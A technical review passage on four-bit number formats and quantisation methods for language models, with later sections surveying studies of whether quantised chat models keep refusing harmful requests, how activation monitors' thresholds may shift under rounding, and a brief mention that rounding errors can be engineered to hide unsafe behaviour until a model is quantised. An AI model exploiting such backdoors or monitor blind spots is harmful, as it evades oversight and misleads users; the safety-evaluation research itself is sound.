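QuaRot uses Hadamard matrices with random signs and needs no training. SpinQuant trains some of its rotations to reduce the loss from rounding. DuQuant builds rotations from the known positions of outliers and reorders the channels so that each block gets a similar share of the outliers. *Pushing the Limits of Block Rotations in Post-Training Quantization* (2026) supports reordering. Its method, MassDiff, reduced the mean four-bit error by 37.5 to 40.5 per cent in four models with blocks of 32.

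Many rotations add no computation when the model runs. *PrefixQuant* (2024) explains that the software can merge a rotation into the preceding weights if only linear operations lie between them. It can't do this at the input of the down-projection, because the gate's nonlinear function comes just before. There the software has to rotate every new vector, using a fast algorithm that works for Hadamard matrices but not for arbitrary ones.

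According to *SignRot* (Gim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), that restriction rules out SpinQuant's trained matrices at the down-projection. Llama models have their massive activations there.

### Why spikes on single tokens resist rotation

Gim and colleagues examined a token in Llama 2 7B whose down-projection input has 11,008 coordinates, one of which has the value 1,510. After rotation, this spike contributes either +14.4 or −14.4 to every coordinate, while all the other values together contribute a spread of only about 0.55. The rotated coordinates therefore form two narrow clusters with nothing between them.

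By their approximation, two clusters appear when the spike has more energy than the rest of the vector combined:

$$M^2 > \sum_{i \ne \text{spike}} x_i^2$$

The outlier of 40 does not meet this condition, because its square, 1,600, is less than the sum of 4,095 ones. If every other coordinate in the Qwen3-32B vector were 12.4, the peak would be about 1,600 times the threshold.

In the Llama example, sixteen levels have to cover a distance of at least 28.8 between the clusters, so the step between levels is at least 1.9, more than three times the spread inside a cluster. Most values in a cluster then round to the same one or two numbers, which erases most of the information about the ordinary values. Without rotation, those values would have rounded to zero, with about the same squared error. Rotation therefore reduces the error little here, and can increase it if a cluster falls between two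 levels. Consistent with this, Czakó and colleagues found that rotation increased the error in the two down-projections of Llama 2 7B with massive activations.

*DFRot* (2024) likewise reports that rotation did not significantly reduce rounding errors on tokens with massive activations. Hadamard rotations clearly outperformed random orthogonal ones at four bits, although the two gave almost the same error on most tokens. The few tokens with massive activations may therefore account for much of the difference.

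SignRot flips the signs of some output coordinates so that the spike shifts all of them in the same direction. In the four-channel example, flipping the second and fourth coordinates gives $(52, 54, 50, 44)$. A zero point then lets the 16 levels cover only 44 to 54, so the step falls to 0.67. On Llama 3 70B, adding SignRot lowered QuaRot's perplexity from 6.16 to 5.88 and SpinQuant's from 6.38 to 5.45.

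The method needs a zero point, which MXFP4 and NVFP4 don't have. It also assumes that one channel dominates on all affected tokens. Gim and colleagues confirmed this for the first layer with massive activations in every model they examined, but some later layers had a different dominant channel.

### Rotation inside small blocks

In a block format, rotating a whole vector can obscure more values than leaving it unrotated. Rotation would spread Qwen3-32B's peak across all 5,120 coordinates, contributing about 494 to each. Every MXFP4 block would then need a scale of 64, which is too coarse to preserve differences of about 12. Without rotation, the peak erases at most the 31 other values in its block, but after a full rotation it obscures nearly every ordinary value of the token.

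Rotating each block separately confines the error to the peak's block, but the 12.4 is still lost. The peak contributes about ±6,245 to every rotated coordinate in its block, and all 32 round to 6,144 or −6,144. Rotating back gives 34,756 for the peak and zero for its neighbours.

Egiazarian, Panferov and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization*, a paper presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, argue that NVFP4's small blocks make the older remedies for outliers largely redundant. They model ordinary activations with a Laplace distribution, which has many values near zero and a heavy tail, and rotated activations with a normal distribution. For large blocks of $G$ values, the share of the signal that escapes rounding to zero is proportional to

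$$(\log G)^2\, G^{-\delta} \ \text{(Laplace)}, \qquad \sqrt{\log G}\; G^{-\delta^2} \ \text{(normal)}$$

where $\delta$ is half the smallest positive element divided by the largest, or 1/24. The second expression shrinks more slowly, so rotation helps when blocks are large enough. In smaller blocks, they expect the original distribution to do better.

The formulas describe a limit, so they can't establish whether a block of 16 values counts as small. At $G = 16$, $G^{-1/24}$ is 0.89, so effects the formulas leave out may matter more. Stronger evidence comes from the weights and activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where rotation raised NVFP4's error for small blocks and lowered it for large ones.

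Another reason is that NVFP4 stores the block maximum almost as accurately as E4M3 would. Rotation removes this advantage by spreading the error evenly over the block. The advantage is smaller in MXFP4, which stores the maximum with only one fraction bit.

### MR-GPTQ

Egiazarian and colleagues developed a method for both formats, based on an earlier one called GPTQ. GPTQ rounds a weight matrix one column at a time. After each column, it adjusts the weights it has not yet rounded to compensate for the error, using calibration inputs to estimate which adjustments best preserve the layer's output. MR-GPTQ adds three steps:

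1. It rotates weights and activations within small blocks.
2. It searches for scales that minimise the squared error, instead of always fitting the block maximum.
3. It chooses the scales before sorting the columns by importance, then restores the original order. This avoids the 10 to 20 per cent slowdown that sorting would otherwise cause when the model runs.

The activations still get plain rounding. The team compared the methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with weights and activations both in four bits. The table gives average accuracy on four tests as a percentage of the 16-bit result:

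| Method | NVFP4 | MXFP4 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain rounding | 94.7 | 87.8 |
| Rotation within blocks | 93.8 | 89.3 |
| QuaRot | 93.8 | 79.7 |
| SpinQuant | 93.4 | 88.0 |
| SmoothQuant | 95.9 | 89.1 |
| GPTQ | 95.9 | 89.5 |
| MR-GPTQ | 96.1 | 93.3 |

Plain rounding to INT8 or FP8 kept more than 99.6 per cent, so going from eight bits to four causes a substantial loss in either four-bit format. The large loss with QuaRot in MXFP4 fits the calculation for a full rotation, although the team didn't test that explanation.

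On NVFP4, the differences between SmoothQuant, GPTQ and MR-GPTQ are too small to rank them. On a less noisy set of tests, MR-GPTQ reached 96.6 per cent, compared with 94.2 per cent for the best version without rotation. Small blocks therefore make rotation less effective, but it can still help when GPTQ can compensate for the errors in the weights.

The team also tested Qwen3-32B, the model in the running example. With plain rounding, it kept 99.8 per cent of its accuracy in NVFP4 and 91.8 per cent in MXFP4. Almost three quarters of the MXFP4 loss came from school mathematics problems, where the score fell from 92.0 to 72.3. Rotation within blocks raised the score to 93.0, but MR-GPTQ raised it to only 82.4. These swings make it hard to rank the methods on this model, and nothing in the test links them to the peak of 35,328.

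A further experiment points to the power-of-two scale as MXFP4's main weakness. The team kept the blocks of 32 and the 8-bit scale but spaced the 256 possible scales more closely, covering only the range that a model needs. With plain rounding, this raised Llama 3 8B's result from 87.8 to 94.3 per cent, close to NVFP4's 94.7. In Qwen3-8B, it closed about half the gap with NVFP4. Standard MXFP4 has up to about 15 per cent higher throughput than NVFP4 on Nvidia's B200 processor.

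### Extra precision for the block maximum

Lee and colleagues' MX+ format improves MXFP4 without changing its scales. The largest value in a block always lies between 4 and 8 after scaling, so its two exponent bits are always the same. MX+ uses them as extra fraction bits, so the maximum can be 4, 4.5, 5 and so on up to 7.5. The largest possible clipping loss falls from 25 to about 6 per cent. An extra byte per block records the position of the maximum, which brings storage to 4.5 bits per value, the same as NVFP4.

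MX+ rounds Qwen3-32B's peak to 36,864, about 4 per cent too large. Its neighbours still become zero, because the scale is still 8,192. A variant, MX++, gives the other 31 values a scale up to 128 times smaller. Here that scale could be as low as 64, so neighbours above 16 could stay nonzero, but 12.4 would still become zero.

Lee and colleagues converted the inputs of all matrix multiplications, including those in attention and the output layer, and measured perplexity on WikiText:

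| Model | 16 bits | MXFP4 | MX+ | MX++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-66B | 9.35 | 209.83 | 11.35 | 11.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.27 | 27.38 | 9.54 | 9.22 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 2.81 | 8.43 | 5.25 | 4.81 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.32 | 9.96 | 5.97 | 5.90 |
| Phi-4 | 6.67 | 8.45 | 7.48 | 7.36 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 5.70 | 12.28 | 7.38 | 7.11 |

These conditions are harsher than those in Egiazarian and colleagues' tests. When Lee and colleagues converted only the multiplications of activations by weights, excluding the output layer, Llama-3.1-8B reached 7.22 with MX+.

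Most of the improvement comes from storing each block's maximum more accurately. MX++ also stores the other values in each block more accurately, but this adds little. These results are consistent with the finding that Llama 2 tolerates small changes to its massive activations, because every block has a maximum, and most of these maxima are ordinary values that MXFP4 stores with unusually large errors.

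On one set of four-choice questions about international law, Llama-3.1-8B scored 82.6 per cent in 16 bits, 24.0 in MXFP4 and 66.1 in MX+. It scored 63.6 in NVFP4, and 71.9 when NVFP4's block maxima also got extra precision.

Current processors need an extra multiplication to use MX+. When only the activations used MX+, reading the prompt took 1.54 times as long as in MXFP4, and complete runs took up to 1.13 times as long. In a simulation of a processor with built-in support, reading the prompt took 0.38 per cent longer on average.

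### Which layers suffer most

Cim, Kandemir and Topcu (2026), in *Diagnosing FP4 inference*, looked for the parts of a model that four-bit rounding harms most. They used three Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5, 7 and 14 billion weights. In the results they tabulate, all seven projections in each layer are in four bits except one type, which stays in 16 bits throughout the model. A large drop in perplexity means that this type was sensitive. (Their description of the method has it the other way round, but the numbers fit the tables' captions.)

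For the 7B model, perplexity on WikiText fell by these amounts:

| Projection kept in 16 bits | NVFP4 (from 6.47) | MXFP4 (from 7.31) | Largest input, relative to the 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down | 0.11 | 0.50 | 80 |
| Up | 0.10 | 0.31 | 5.5 |
| Gate | 0.08 | 0.23 | 5.5 |
| Attention output | 0.04 | 0.13 | 3.4 |
| Value | 0.03 | 0.15 | 4.4 |
| Key | 0.02 | 0.10 | 4.3 |
| Query | 0.02 | 0.07 | 4.4 |

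The down-projection has by far the most extreme inputs, which fits its high sensitivity. But the up-projection is nearly as sensitive in NVFP4, even though its outliers are much milder. Cim and colleagues conclude that outliers only partly explain the pattern of sensitivity.

The gate projection strengthens that conclusion. It receives the same input as the up projection but is less sensitive in all three models, so the difference must come from the weights or from how the model uses each projection's output. Matrix size may also matter, because the feed-forward matrices have many more weights than the attention matrices, and keeping a larger matrix in 16 bits avoids more rounding.

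The results by depth are also mixed. In Qwen2.5-7B, the last layer's down-projection was the most sensitive in both MXFP4 and NVFP4. The model cancels its largest activation one layer earlier, so this activation alone probably doesn't explain the result. In the 0.5B model, the first few layers were also highly sensitive in MXFP4.

### Training in four bits

Quantisation-aware training continues to train a model while rounding its values, so that the weights can adapt. *ReQAT* (2026) reports that large activations in MXFP4 are especially harmful at the down-projection, whose input comes from SwiGLU. Leaving that projection unrounded substantially reduced the training loss. Rotating values within blocks gave almost the same loss even with the projection in MXFP4. For NVFP4, the method skips rotation because the smaller blocks and finer scales already limit the damage from outliers enough.

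Egiazarian and colleagues also found that rotation helps MXFP4. After quantisation-aware training, Llama-3.2-1B kept 68.2 per cent of its 16-bit accuracy without rotation and 84.6 per cent with it. Plain rounding without training gave 67.7 per cent, so training barely helped until rotation reduced the outliers.

Training a model from scratch in four bits is harder. Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes runs of a 1.2-billion-weight model on a trillion tokens. With every linear layer in NVFP4 and no further measures, training diverged. It converged when either the last four blocks or the first two and last two stayed in bfloat16, but not when only the first four did. The last layers had larger rounding errors in the gradients of their weights. These errors don't have to come from large activations in the forward pass, so the runs are weaker evidence about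 spikes than the experiments on the down-projection.

### Four-bit weights and four-bit activations

A model published as MXFP4 or NVFP4 may still compute its activations in 16 bits. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models with the weights of their experts in MXFP4 and recommends bfloat16 for activations. With activations in bfloat16, the peak of 43,008 in gpt-oss-20b doesn't share a four-bit block with ordinary activations. Nvidia's FP4 version of DeepSeek-R1, by contrast, uses four bits for both weights and activations in the linear layers of its transformer blocks.

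In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, plain rounding of the weights alone kept 98.0 per cent of the 16-bit accuracy in NVFP4 and 95.6 per cent in MXFP4. Rounding the activations as well lowered this to 94.7 per cent in NVFP4 and 87.8 per cent in MXFP4, so activations account for more than half of the total loss in both formats. Lee and colleagues found a sharper contrast between weights and activations in MXFP4, where converting only the weights barely raised perplexity but converting only the activations raised it substantially.

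The benefit of four-bit activations depends on how many requests a system processes at once. With few requests, the processor spends most of its time loading weights from memory, and Egiazarian and colleagues recommend converting only the weights to four bits. With many requests, arithmetic takes most of the time, and four-bit activations make it faster. With their MXFP4 software, Llama-3.3-70B processed up to 2.2 times as many tokens per second as it did in bfloat16.

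## Refusal tests on four-bit copies of chat models

Accuracy and perplexity, the usual measures of a four-bit copy, don't show whether a chat model still refuses the requests it refused before quantisation. Developers usually test refusal on the 16-bit original, but people with laptops and phones often run a four-bit copy that someone else made. The test results apply to that copy only if rounding doesn't change what the model refuses, and audits have produced conflicting results on whether it does.

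*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) is the study with the most careful controls. It covers three small chat models, Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. The main four-bit builds round only the weights, with a separate scale for each group of 64, so clipped or coarsely rounded activations can't explain any of Kaya's findings.

### Replies that change while the rate stays the same

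Kaya gave the same prompts to each build and its original, always letting the model pick its most likely next token. Another language model, the judge, then decided whether each reply did what the prompt asked. Suppose that on $b$ of $n$ prompts only the quantised build complied, and on $c$ prompts only the original did. Then

$$\text{shift} = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \text{changed labels} = \frac{b+c}{n}$$

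A build can change many labels and still have a shift of zero, if $b$ and $c$ are equal.

The three 8-bit builds predicted reference text almost exactly as well as the originals, yet only 8, 35 and 7 per cent of their replies matched the original's word for word. The judge's label changed on 9.6, 10.1 and 3.0 per cent of prompts, but the compliance rate changed by only +0.7, −1.2 and −1.2 percentage points, with intervals that all include zero. Rerunning the original weights of two models reproduced 100 replies exactly, so the software wasn't adding randomness. Kaya attributes the different replies to a tiny numerical difference that changes one early token, which then affects the rest of the reply.

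At four bits, labels changed on 18.0, 18.5 and 8.0 per cent of the same prompts. Two runs of the original Llama-3.2-3B with random sampling disagreed on 18.9 per cent, so a few prompts that a copy answers and the original refused are poor evidence that quantisation weakened refusal. A shift in the refusal rate is better evidence if it is clearly larger than the shift in the 8-bit build.

### Two shifts of opposite sign

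Kaya tested two settings. In the forced start, the model continues a reply that already begins with eight tokens of compliance, for each of 562 harmful requests. In the free start, the model writes the whole reply itself, for 400 prompts written to get around refusal. The table gives the shifts in compliance, as scored by the judge, in percentage points. A positive number means more compliance.

| Model | Forced start, 4 bits | Free start, 4 bits |
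|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +6.2 (+2.8 to +9.8) | −2.3 (−6.5 to +2.0) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0 (−3.0 to +3.0) | −10.3 (−14.0 to −6.2) |
| Qwen3-4B | −1.6 (−3.6 to +0.4) | +3.8 (+0.2 to +7.5) |

The ranges are 95 per cent intervals, except for Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B in the forced start, where they are 90 per cent intervals. Only two shifts were significant after correction for multiple tests. Four-bit Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content 24.2 per cent of the time, up from 18.0 per cent, and four-bit Llama-3.2-3B complied 34.8 per cent of the time, down from 45.0 per cent. The 8-bit build of Llama-3.2-3B moved by −1.3 points in the free start, with an interval that includes zero.

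In an exploratory comparison, Llama's four-bit build also refused more harmless requests written in the style of an attack (15.2 per cent instead of 9.5), but it refused plainly worded harmless requests about as often as before. Its shift therefore isn't an improvement in judgement. The results for Qwen3-4B show how small samples can mislead. Its four-bit build complied 10.0 points more often on an earlier set of 200 prompts, but only 3.8 points more often on the 400 new prompts.

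For Qwen2.5-3B in the forced start, the shift was much larger under human labels than under the judge, at +19.4 points, with an interval from +6.0 to +33.4. Part of the gap comes from how the judge and the human labellers treated unfinished replies. Kaya stopped every reply after 128 tokens, and 85 per cent of the four-bit build's replies reached that limit. The judge tended to count a reply only if it contained harmful content, while the labellers also counted replies that had clearly begun to deliver it.

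The size of the human estimate is less certain than its sign. Kaya, the only annotator, labelled all 101 pairs of replies on which the judge's verdicts differed, without knowing which build wrote each reply. Only the four-bit reply was harmful in 34 pairs, and only the original's was in 9. This is strong evidence for the sign, but it accounts for only $(34-9)/562$, or 4.4 points, of the estimate. The other 15 points come from random samples of pairs on which the judge's verdicts matched. In the largest such group, 25 labelled pairs represent 393 prompts, so each pair can move the estimate by 2.8 points, and about five pairs probably account for most of the 15 points.

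### Mirrored, shuffled and rescaled errors

A four-bit build is one of countless ways to change the weights by a given amount. Perhaps any change of that size would make Qwen2.5-3B more compliant and Llama-3.2-3B less so. To find out, Kaya wrote the rounding error as $E = \hat{W} - W$, where $W$ holds the original weights and $\hat{W}$ the rounded ones, and built 16-bit models with altered versions of it:

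- The mirrored build, $W - E$, reverses the sign of every error.
- The shuffled builds rearrange the errors within each group of 64 weights.
- The Gaussian builds replace the errors with random noise of the same total size in each row of the matrix.
- The rescaled builds use $\tfrac{1}{2}E$ or $2E$.

| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| Four-bit build | +6.2 | −10.3 |
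| Same error, 16-bit model | +4.8 | −10.7 |
| Half the error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the error | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| Mirrored error | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled error, three versions | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian noise, three versions | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |

A linear approximation makes sense of most of this. If $g_i$ is the effect of a small increase in weight $i$ on the compliance rate, then an error scaled by $a$ shifts the rate by about

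$$a \sum_i g_i E_i$$

Halving the error halves the sum, and mirroring the error reverses the sum's sign. Shuffled or random errors give sums that can be positive or negative and average near zero. The measured averages were +0.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B (−2.1 to +2.8) and −1.1 for Llama-3.2-3B (−4.0 to +1.8). Neither mirrored build differs significantly from its original, but each differs clearly from the real four-bit build of the same model.

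Noise of the right size can also change refusal considerably, so these results don't show that rounding error is especially harmful. One Gaussian build of Llama-3.2-3B shifted by +6.5 points and one shuffled build by −7.3. The controls suggest that the particular pattern of errors determines the direction of the shift. The evidence is weaker for Llama-3.2-3B than for Qwen2.5-3B. Llama's six random builds have a standard deviation of about 5 points, which puts the real build less than two standard deviations from their mean, and Kaya's intervals account for the choice of prompts but not the choice of random errors. The three shuffled builds also have an average shift almost half that of the real build, which may be chance or may be because shuffling preserves the average error in each group.

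Other four-bit methods provide a further test because they produce different errors. AWQ, which rescales channels before rounding so that weights multiplied by large activations lose less precision, shifted Qwen2.5-3B by +4.8 points but Llama-3.2-3B by only +1.0. Q4_K_M, a popular llama.cpp format, shifted neither model significantly. An MXFP4 build shifted Llama-3.2-3B by −16.0 points, even though its errors were almost uncorrelated with those of the default build. Llama-3.2-3B may therefore have a general tendency to refuse more after rounding, beyond the effect of the specific error.

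The half-error build matters most for anyone who checks copies by perplexity. In Llama-3.2-3B, it raised the loss by only 0.005 per token, or about half a per cent in perplexity, yet the model already complied 5.8 points less often (−9.2 to −2.2). Conversely, MXFP4 damaged Qwen2.5-3B's predictions more than any other working format but changed its forced-start behaviour by only −0.7 points.

Large activations could still contribute, because a rounding error in a weight that multiplies an outlier channel changes the output more than the same error elsewhere. The AWQ results are consistent with this effect mattering for Llama-3.2-3B and not for Qwen2.5-3B, but AWQ changes the whole pattern of errors, so the results can't isolate the effect of the outlier channels.

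### The refusal direction and activation monitors

Andy Arditi and co-workers found that one direction in the residual stream largely controls refusal in many chat models. If $\mathbf{r}$ is a unit vector in that direction and $\mathbf{h}$ is the model's residual-stream vector just before it continues the reply, then $\mathbf{r} \cdot \mathbf{h}$ measures the model's tendency to refuse. Quantisation might affect refusal by changing this value.

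The refusal measure moved in the expected direction. In the forced start, the four-bit build of Qwen2.5-3B lowered it by 0.80 (0.74 to 0.87), and the mirrored build raised it by 0.13. In the free start, four-bit Llama-3.2-3B raised it by 0.13, and the mirrored build lowered it by 0.13. But the measure predicted behaviour poorly. A Gaussian build of Qwen2.5-3B lowered it by 0.66 without making the model significantly more compliant. The real four-bit build lowered it by 1.42 in the free start, where compliance didn't rise. In Llama-3.2-3B, doubling the error produced the largest rise in refusal but moved the measure in the wrong direction.

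In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested whether quantisation changes the refusal direction. The cosine similarity between the original and new directions stayed above 0.97 in every quantised build tested, including builds that had lost much of their tendency to refuse. Neurons that responded differently to harmful and harmless prompts had 1.39 times as much rounding error as other neurons, but this was equally true in builds that still refused.

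These results matter for activation monitors, which read a model's internal vectors and raise an alarm when a score such as $\mathbf{r} \cdot \mathbf{h}$ crosses a threshold. If quantisation preserves the direction, the monitor would still measure roughly the same thing. The old threshold may no longer work, though, because a uniform drop of 0.80 shifts every prompt towards the same side of it. Neither Kaya nor Kadadekar measured how many alarms a monitor would miss or raise by mistake on a quantised model, so the practical effect is uncertain.

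Rounding a massive activation could also distort the score of a monitor that reads it. If the monitor gives the channel with the Qwen3-32B peak a weight of 0.01, rounding a value near 35,328 can change the score by up to 1.28 in bfloat16 and up to about 12.6 in scaled E4M3. An ordinary value of 12.4 with the same weight contributes only 0.124 to the score. The monitor could avoid most of this error by ignoring that channel or by reading tokens without massive activations.

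### Why the audits disagree

Kadadekar audited six models in seven llama.cpp formats, along with 11 four-bit builds made with AWQ or GPTQ. All of these are formats for weights. In seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds, refusal fell by 12 to 68 points while a text-quality score stayed within 2 points of the original or improved. The largest drop was in a GPTQ build of Llama 3.2 1B. By the judge's labels, refusal changed by no more than 3 points in any Q4_K_M build, which agrees with Kaya's result for that format.

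In *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, Prasad and Pal (2026) tested nine models at six sampling temperatures, with weights in 8 bits (GPTQ) and 4 bits (AWQ). At four bits, the success rate of attacks stayed the same or fell in seven models. The clearest deterioration was in SmolLM3-3B, which had the weakest safety training to begin with. Its attack success rate rose from 18.5 to 36.0 per cent. Higher temperatures made the decisions of vulnerable models much less stable, but Prasad and Pal found no sign that temperature and quantisation systematically worsened each other's effects.

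Differences between builds explain some of the disagreement. Kadadekar's GPTQ build of Llama 3.2 3B refused 20.9 points less often than the original, while Kaya's GPTQ build of the same model became 5.2 points less compliant. The two tests used different prompts, but the software also differed, and GPTQ chooses its rounding according to calibration data. Two builds of the same model made with the same method can therefore contain quite different rounding errors. An attacker can also engineer the rounding error so that a model behaves well at full precision and badly once quantised.

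The choice of prompts can change the sign too. Kaya cites a study of sixteen models in which Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama found that quantisation shrinks decision margins instead of only adding random noise. Let $m$ be a model's margin on one prompt, positive if it refuses and negative if it complies. A simple description of what rounding does is

$$m' = c\,m + e, \qquad 0 < c < 1$$

where $c$ is the shrinkage and $e$ an error. Shrinkage alone never changes a decision, because $cm$ has the same sign as $m$. It makes a change easier: with $m = 1$ and $c = 0.7$, an error of −0.7 is enough to bring the model to the boundary, where −1 was necessary before.

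Suppose that a set of prompts contains 30 weak refusals and 10 weak compliances, and that quantisation errors flip half of each. The model then complies with 15 prompts it used to refuse and refuses 5 it used to answer, so compliance rises by 10 even though both kinds of response are equally likely to flip. If the two numbers were swapped, compliance would fall by 10. An audit of a model that refused almost every prompt before quantisation can find little except deterioration. Llama-3.2-3B had more room to become stricter, since it complied with 45 per cent of the free-start prompts before quantisation.

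*Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports higher attack success with every quantization method tested. On the standard test, the 16-bit Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with 0.3 per cent of harmful requests. The figure of 42.4 per cent for four-bit AWQ comes from a harder test that varies the sampling settings, so it is comparable with the 16-bit model's 25.1 per cent at the same setting, not with the 0.3 per cent. The increase was therefore 17.3 points. At another setting, attack success rose from 29.8 per cent to 37.1 with four-bit weights and to 35.5 with eight-bit weights. An eight-bit step is 17 times finer than a four-bit step over the same range, so the nearly equal increases suggest that something besides rounding contributed.

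The other three methods in *Q-resafe* also fine-tune the model, and fine-tuning can weaken refusal by itself, even on harmless data. With harmless examples, attack success for four-bit Llama-2-7B-Chat was between 16.9 and 42.3 per cent. With ten harmful examples, it rose to between 71.2 and 85.3 per cent. These experiments are good evidence that the data used during quantisation needs checking, but they can't separate the effects of rounding from those of training. AWQ and two of the fine-tuning methods, AQLM and QLoRA, round only the weights, while LLM-QAT can also round activations.

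In a larger audit of 66 quantised variants, Kharinaev and co-workers found no method consistently the safest, according to Kaya. Kaya doesn't specify whether activations were rounded in either this audit or the study by Wu and co-workers.

In *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of methods that round weights to 3 or 4 bits, in models with 7 to 70 billion weights. The sizes of the two methods' errors on individual web texts had an average correlation of 0.82, and the magnitude of the original model's residual stream helped predict them. This is compatible with Kaya's findings, because several methods may disturb the same inputs most while each build's own errors determine whether refusal rises or falls.

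### Refusal when activations are rounded too

Few safety tests round activations, although these are the tests that bear most directly on rare large values. Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026), in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, tested three chat models in FP8, LLM.int8() and SmoothQuant, which round weights and activations to 8 bits, and in GPTQ and AWQ, which round only weights, to 4 bits. These are the percentages of harmful English requests that succeeded and of safe replies to harmful requests in Arabic:

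| Model and test | 16 bits | FP8 | LLM.int8() | SmoothQuant | GPTQ | AWQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B, English attacks | 9.3 | 9.3 | 9.7 | 100 | 8.7 | 8.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, English attacks | 9.7 | 9.7 | 8.7 | 10.3 | 11.0 | 9.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, English attacks | 12.7 | 12.3 | 12.7 | 15.3 | 15.0 | 14.0 |
| Gemma-7B, safe in Arabic | 57.1 | 57.7 | 58.8 | 0 | 55.8 | 56.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, safe in Arabic | 31.9 | 30.4 | 28.3 | 26.5 | 15.3 | 24.7 |
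| Qwen2.5-7B, safe in Arabic | 81.4 | 79.2 | 81.8 | 79.8 | 72.3 | 77.6 |

Rounding activations to 8 bits changed little in English, apart from one failure. In Arabic, 4-bit weights usually did more damage than 8-bit weights and activations together. The GPTQ build of Llama-3.1-8B had the largest drop, but its score on multiple-choice questions about safety also fell from 76.5 to 34.7 per cent, so the build may have been generally faulty. *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* (2024), an older comparison, also found that safety stayed intact under 8-bit weights and activations but was often lower under 4-bit weights alone.

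Gemma-7B with SmoothQuant produced only invalid or irrelevant replies, but automatic classifiers on two English tests scored every one as a successful attack. The Arabic test had a separate category for such replies, so its figure of 0 per cent safe doesn't mean that the replies were harmful. Al Hakim and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes this kind of failure to activation spikes in models with gated feed-forward blocks. That can't be the whole explanation, because Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B also have such blocks and worked with SmoothQuant. Another explanation, still untested, is that the calibration texts may have lacked the special opening token on which Gemma-7B's massive activations depend, making the scale set in advance too small. Consistent with this, FP8 and LLM.int8(), which set their scales as the model runs, left Gemma-7B's refusals almost intact.

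More direct evidence comes from the key-value cache, which stores the keys and values of earlier tokens. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, left the weights in 16 bits and rounded only these activations, in eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights. With a 4-bit cache and one scale per token, the share of the original model's refusals that turned into compliance was 0.8 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B, 15.2 per cent in Mistral-7B and 90.3 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B. Mistral's perplexity rose by only 3 per cent. Qwen's had already risen 1,803-fold at 6 bits, so a perplexity test would have revealed Qwen's failure.

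This measure ignores changes from compliance to refusal, so it can exceed zero even when the overall rate stays the same. In Kaya's forced start, the 8-bit build of Qwen2.5-3B would score about 6 per cent despite showing no significant shift. Xu and colleagues used requests that models refuse more firmly, and Qwen2.5-7B with a simulated 8-bit integer cache scored 0.2 per cent. Chance changes from refusal to compliance are therefore unlikely to explain the largest losses.

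In the serving program vLLM, Qwen2.5-7B lost 30.3 per cent of its refusals with a cache in E5M2 and 7.1 per cent with one in E4M3. The coarser rounding of E5M2 is a more likely cause than clipping, which would have produced the larger loss with E4M3 because that format has the narrower range.

Xu and colleagues argue that outlier channels do the damage in some models by setting a scale that is too coarse for the channels on which refusal depends. If an outlier channel covers a range of 60, then 4 bits give a step of 60/15, or 4, and a channel with a range of 2 may collapse to a single value. With its own scale, its step would be 0.13. For a set $S$ of channels that matter for refusal, with ranges $R_c$, and a largest range $R$ in the whole tensor, they derive the share of the squared error that separate scales would remove:

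$$1 - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{c \in S} \frac{R_c^2}{R^2}$$

In the example this is 99.9 per cent. If the refusal channels are the outliers, it is close to zero, and separate scales don't help. The formula is better as a rough guide than as a prediction, because it assumes that values spread over many steps, which isn't true of a collapsed channel.

Giving each group of 64 channels its own scale produced results that fit this account in some models. It cut the loss of refusals from 92.0 to 2.7 per cent in Gemma 2 9B with a 2-bit cache, and from 15.2 to 7.3 per cent in Mistral-7B with a 4-bit cache. In Qwen2.5-7B the loss fell only from 90.3 to 88.2 per cent, but keeping the cache of the first two layers in 16 bits reduced it to 1.9 per cent. Finer scales also reduce rounding error everywhere, so the improvement in Gemma and Mistral doesn't prove that a few refusal channels were responsible. *The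 Channel Geometry of Refusal* attributes the differences between models to their post-training, the stage that teaches them to refuse, rather than their architecture.

The cache experiments concern keys and values, whereas Llama's massive activations occur in the inputs of the down-projection. None of these audits tested refusal in a model that rounds its activations to MXFP4 or NVFP4 throughout. A direct test of clipping would take two copies of a model with the same weights, clip the largest activations in only one, and compare their refusals prompt by prompt.

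## Rare outputs: rounded token probabilities and estimates of rare behaviour

Whether a chat model refuses can depend on one token, and the model picks each token from a list of rounded numbers. Its output layer multiplies the final vector by a large matrix, which gives one number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

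$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

In bfloat16, logits between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, and $e^{0.125}$ is 1.133. Two tokens with logits in this range are therefore either equally likely, or one is at least about 13 per cent more likely than the other. Logits of 20.05 and 19.95 both become 20, so a program that always picks the most likely token has to break the tie arbitrarily, for example by position in the vocabulary. In float16, the spacing is 0.016, which reduces the smallest nonzero difference in relative probability to about 1.6 per cent.

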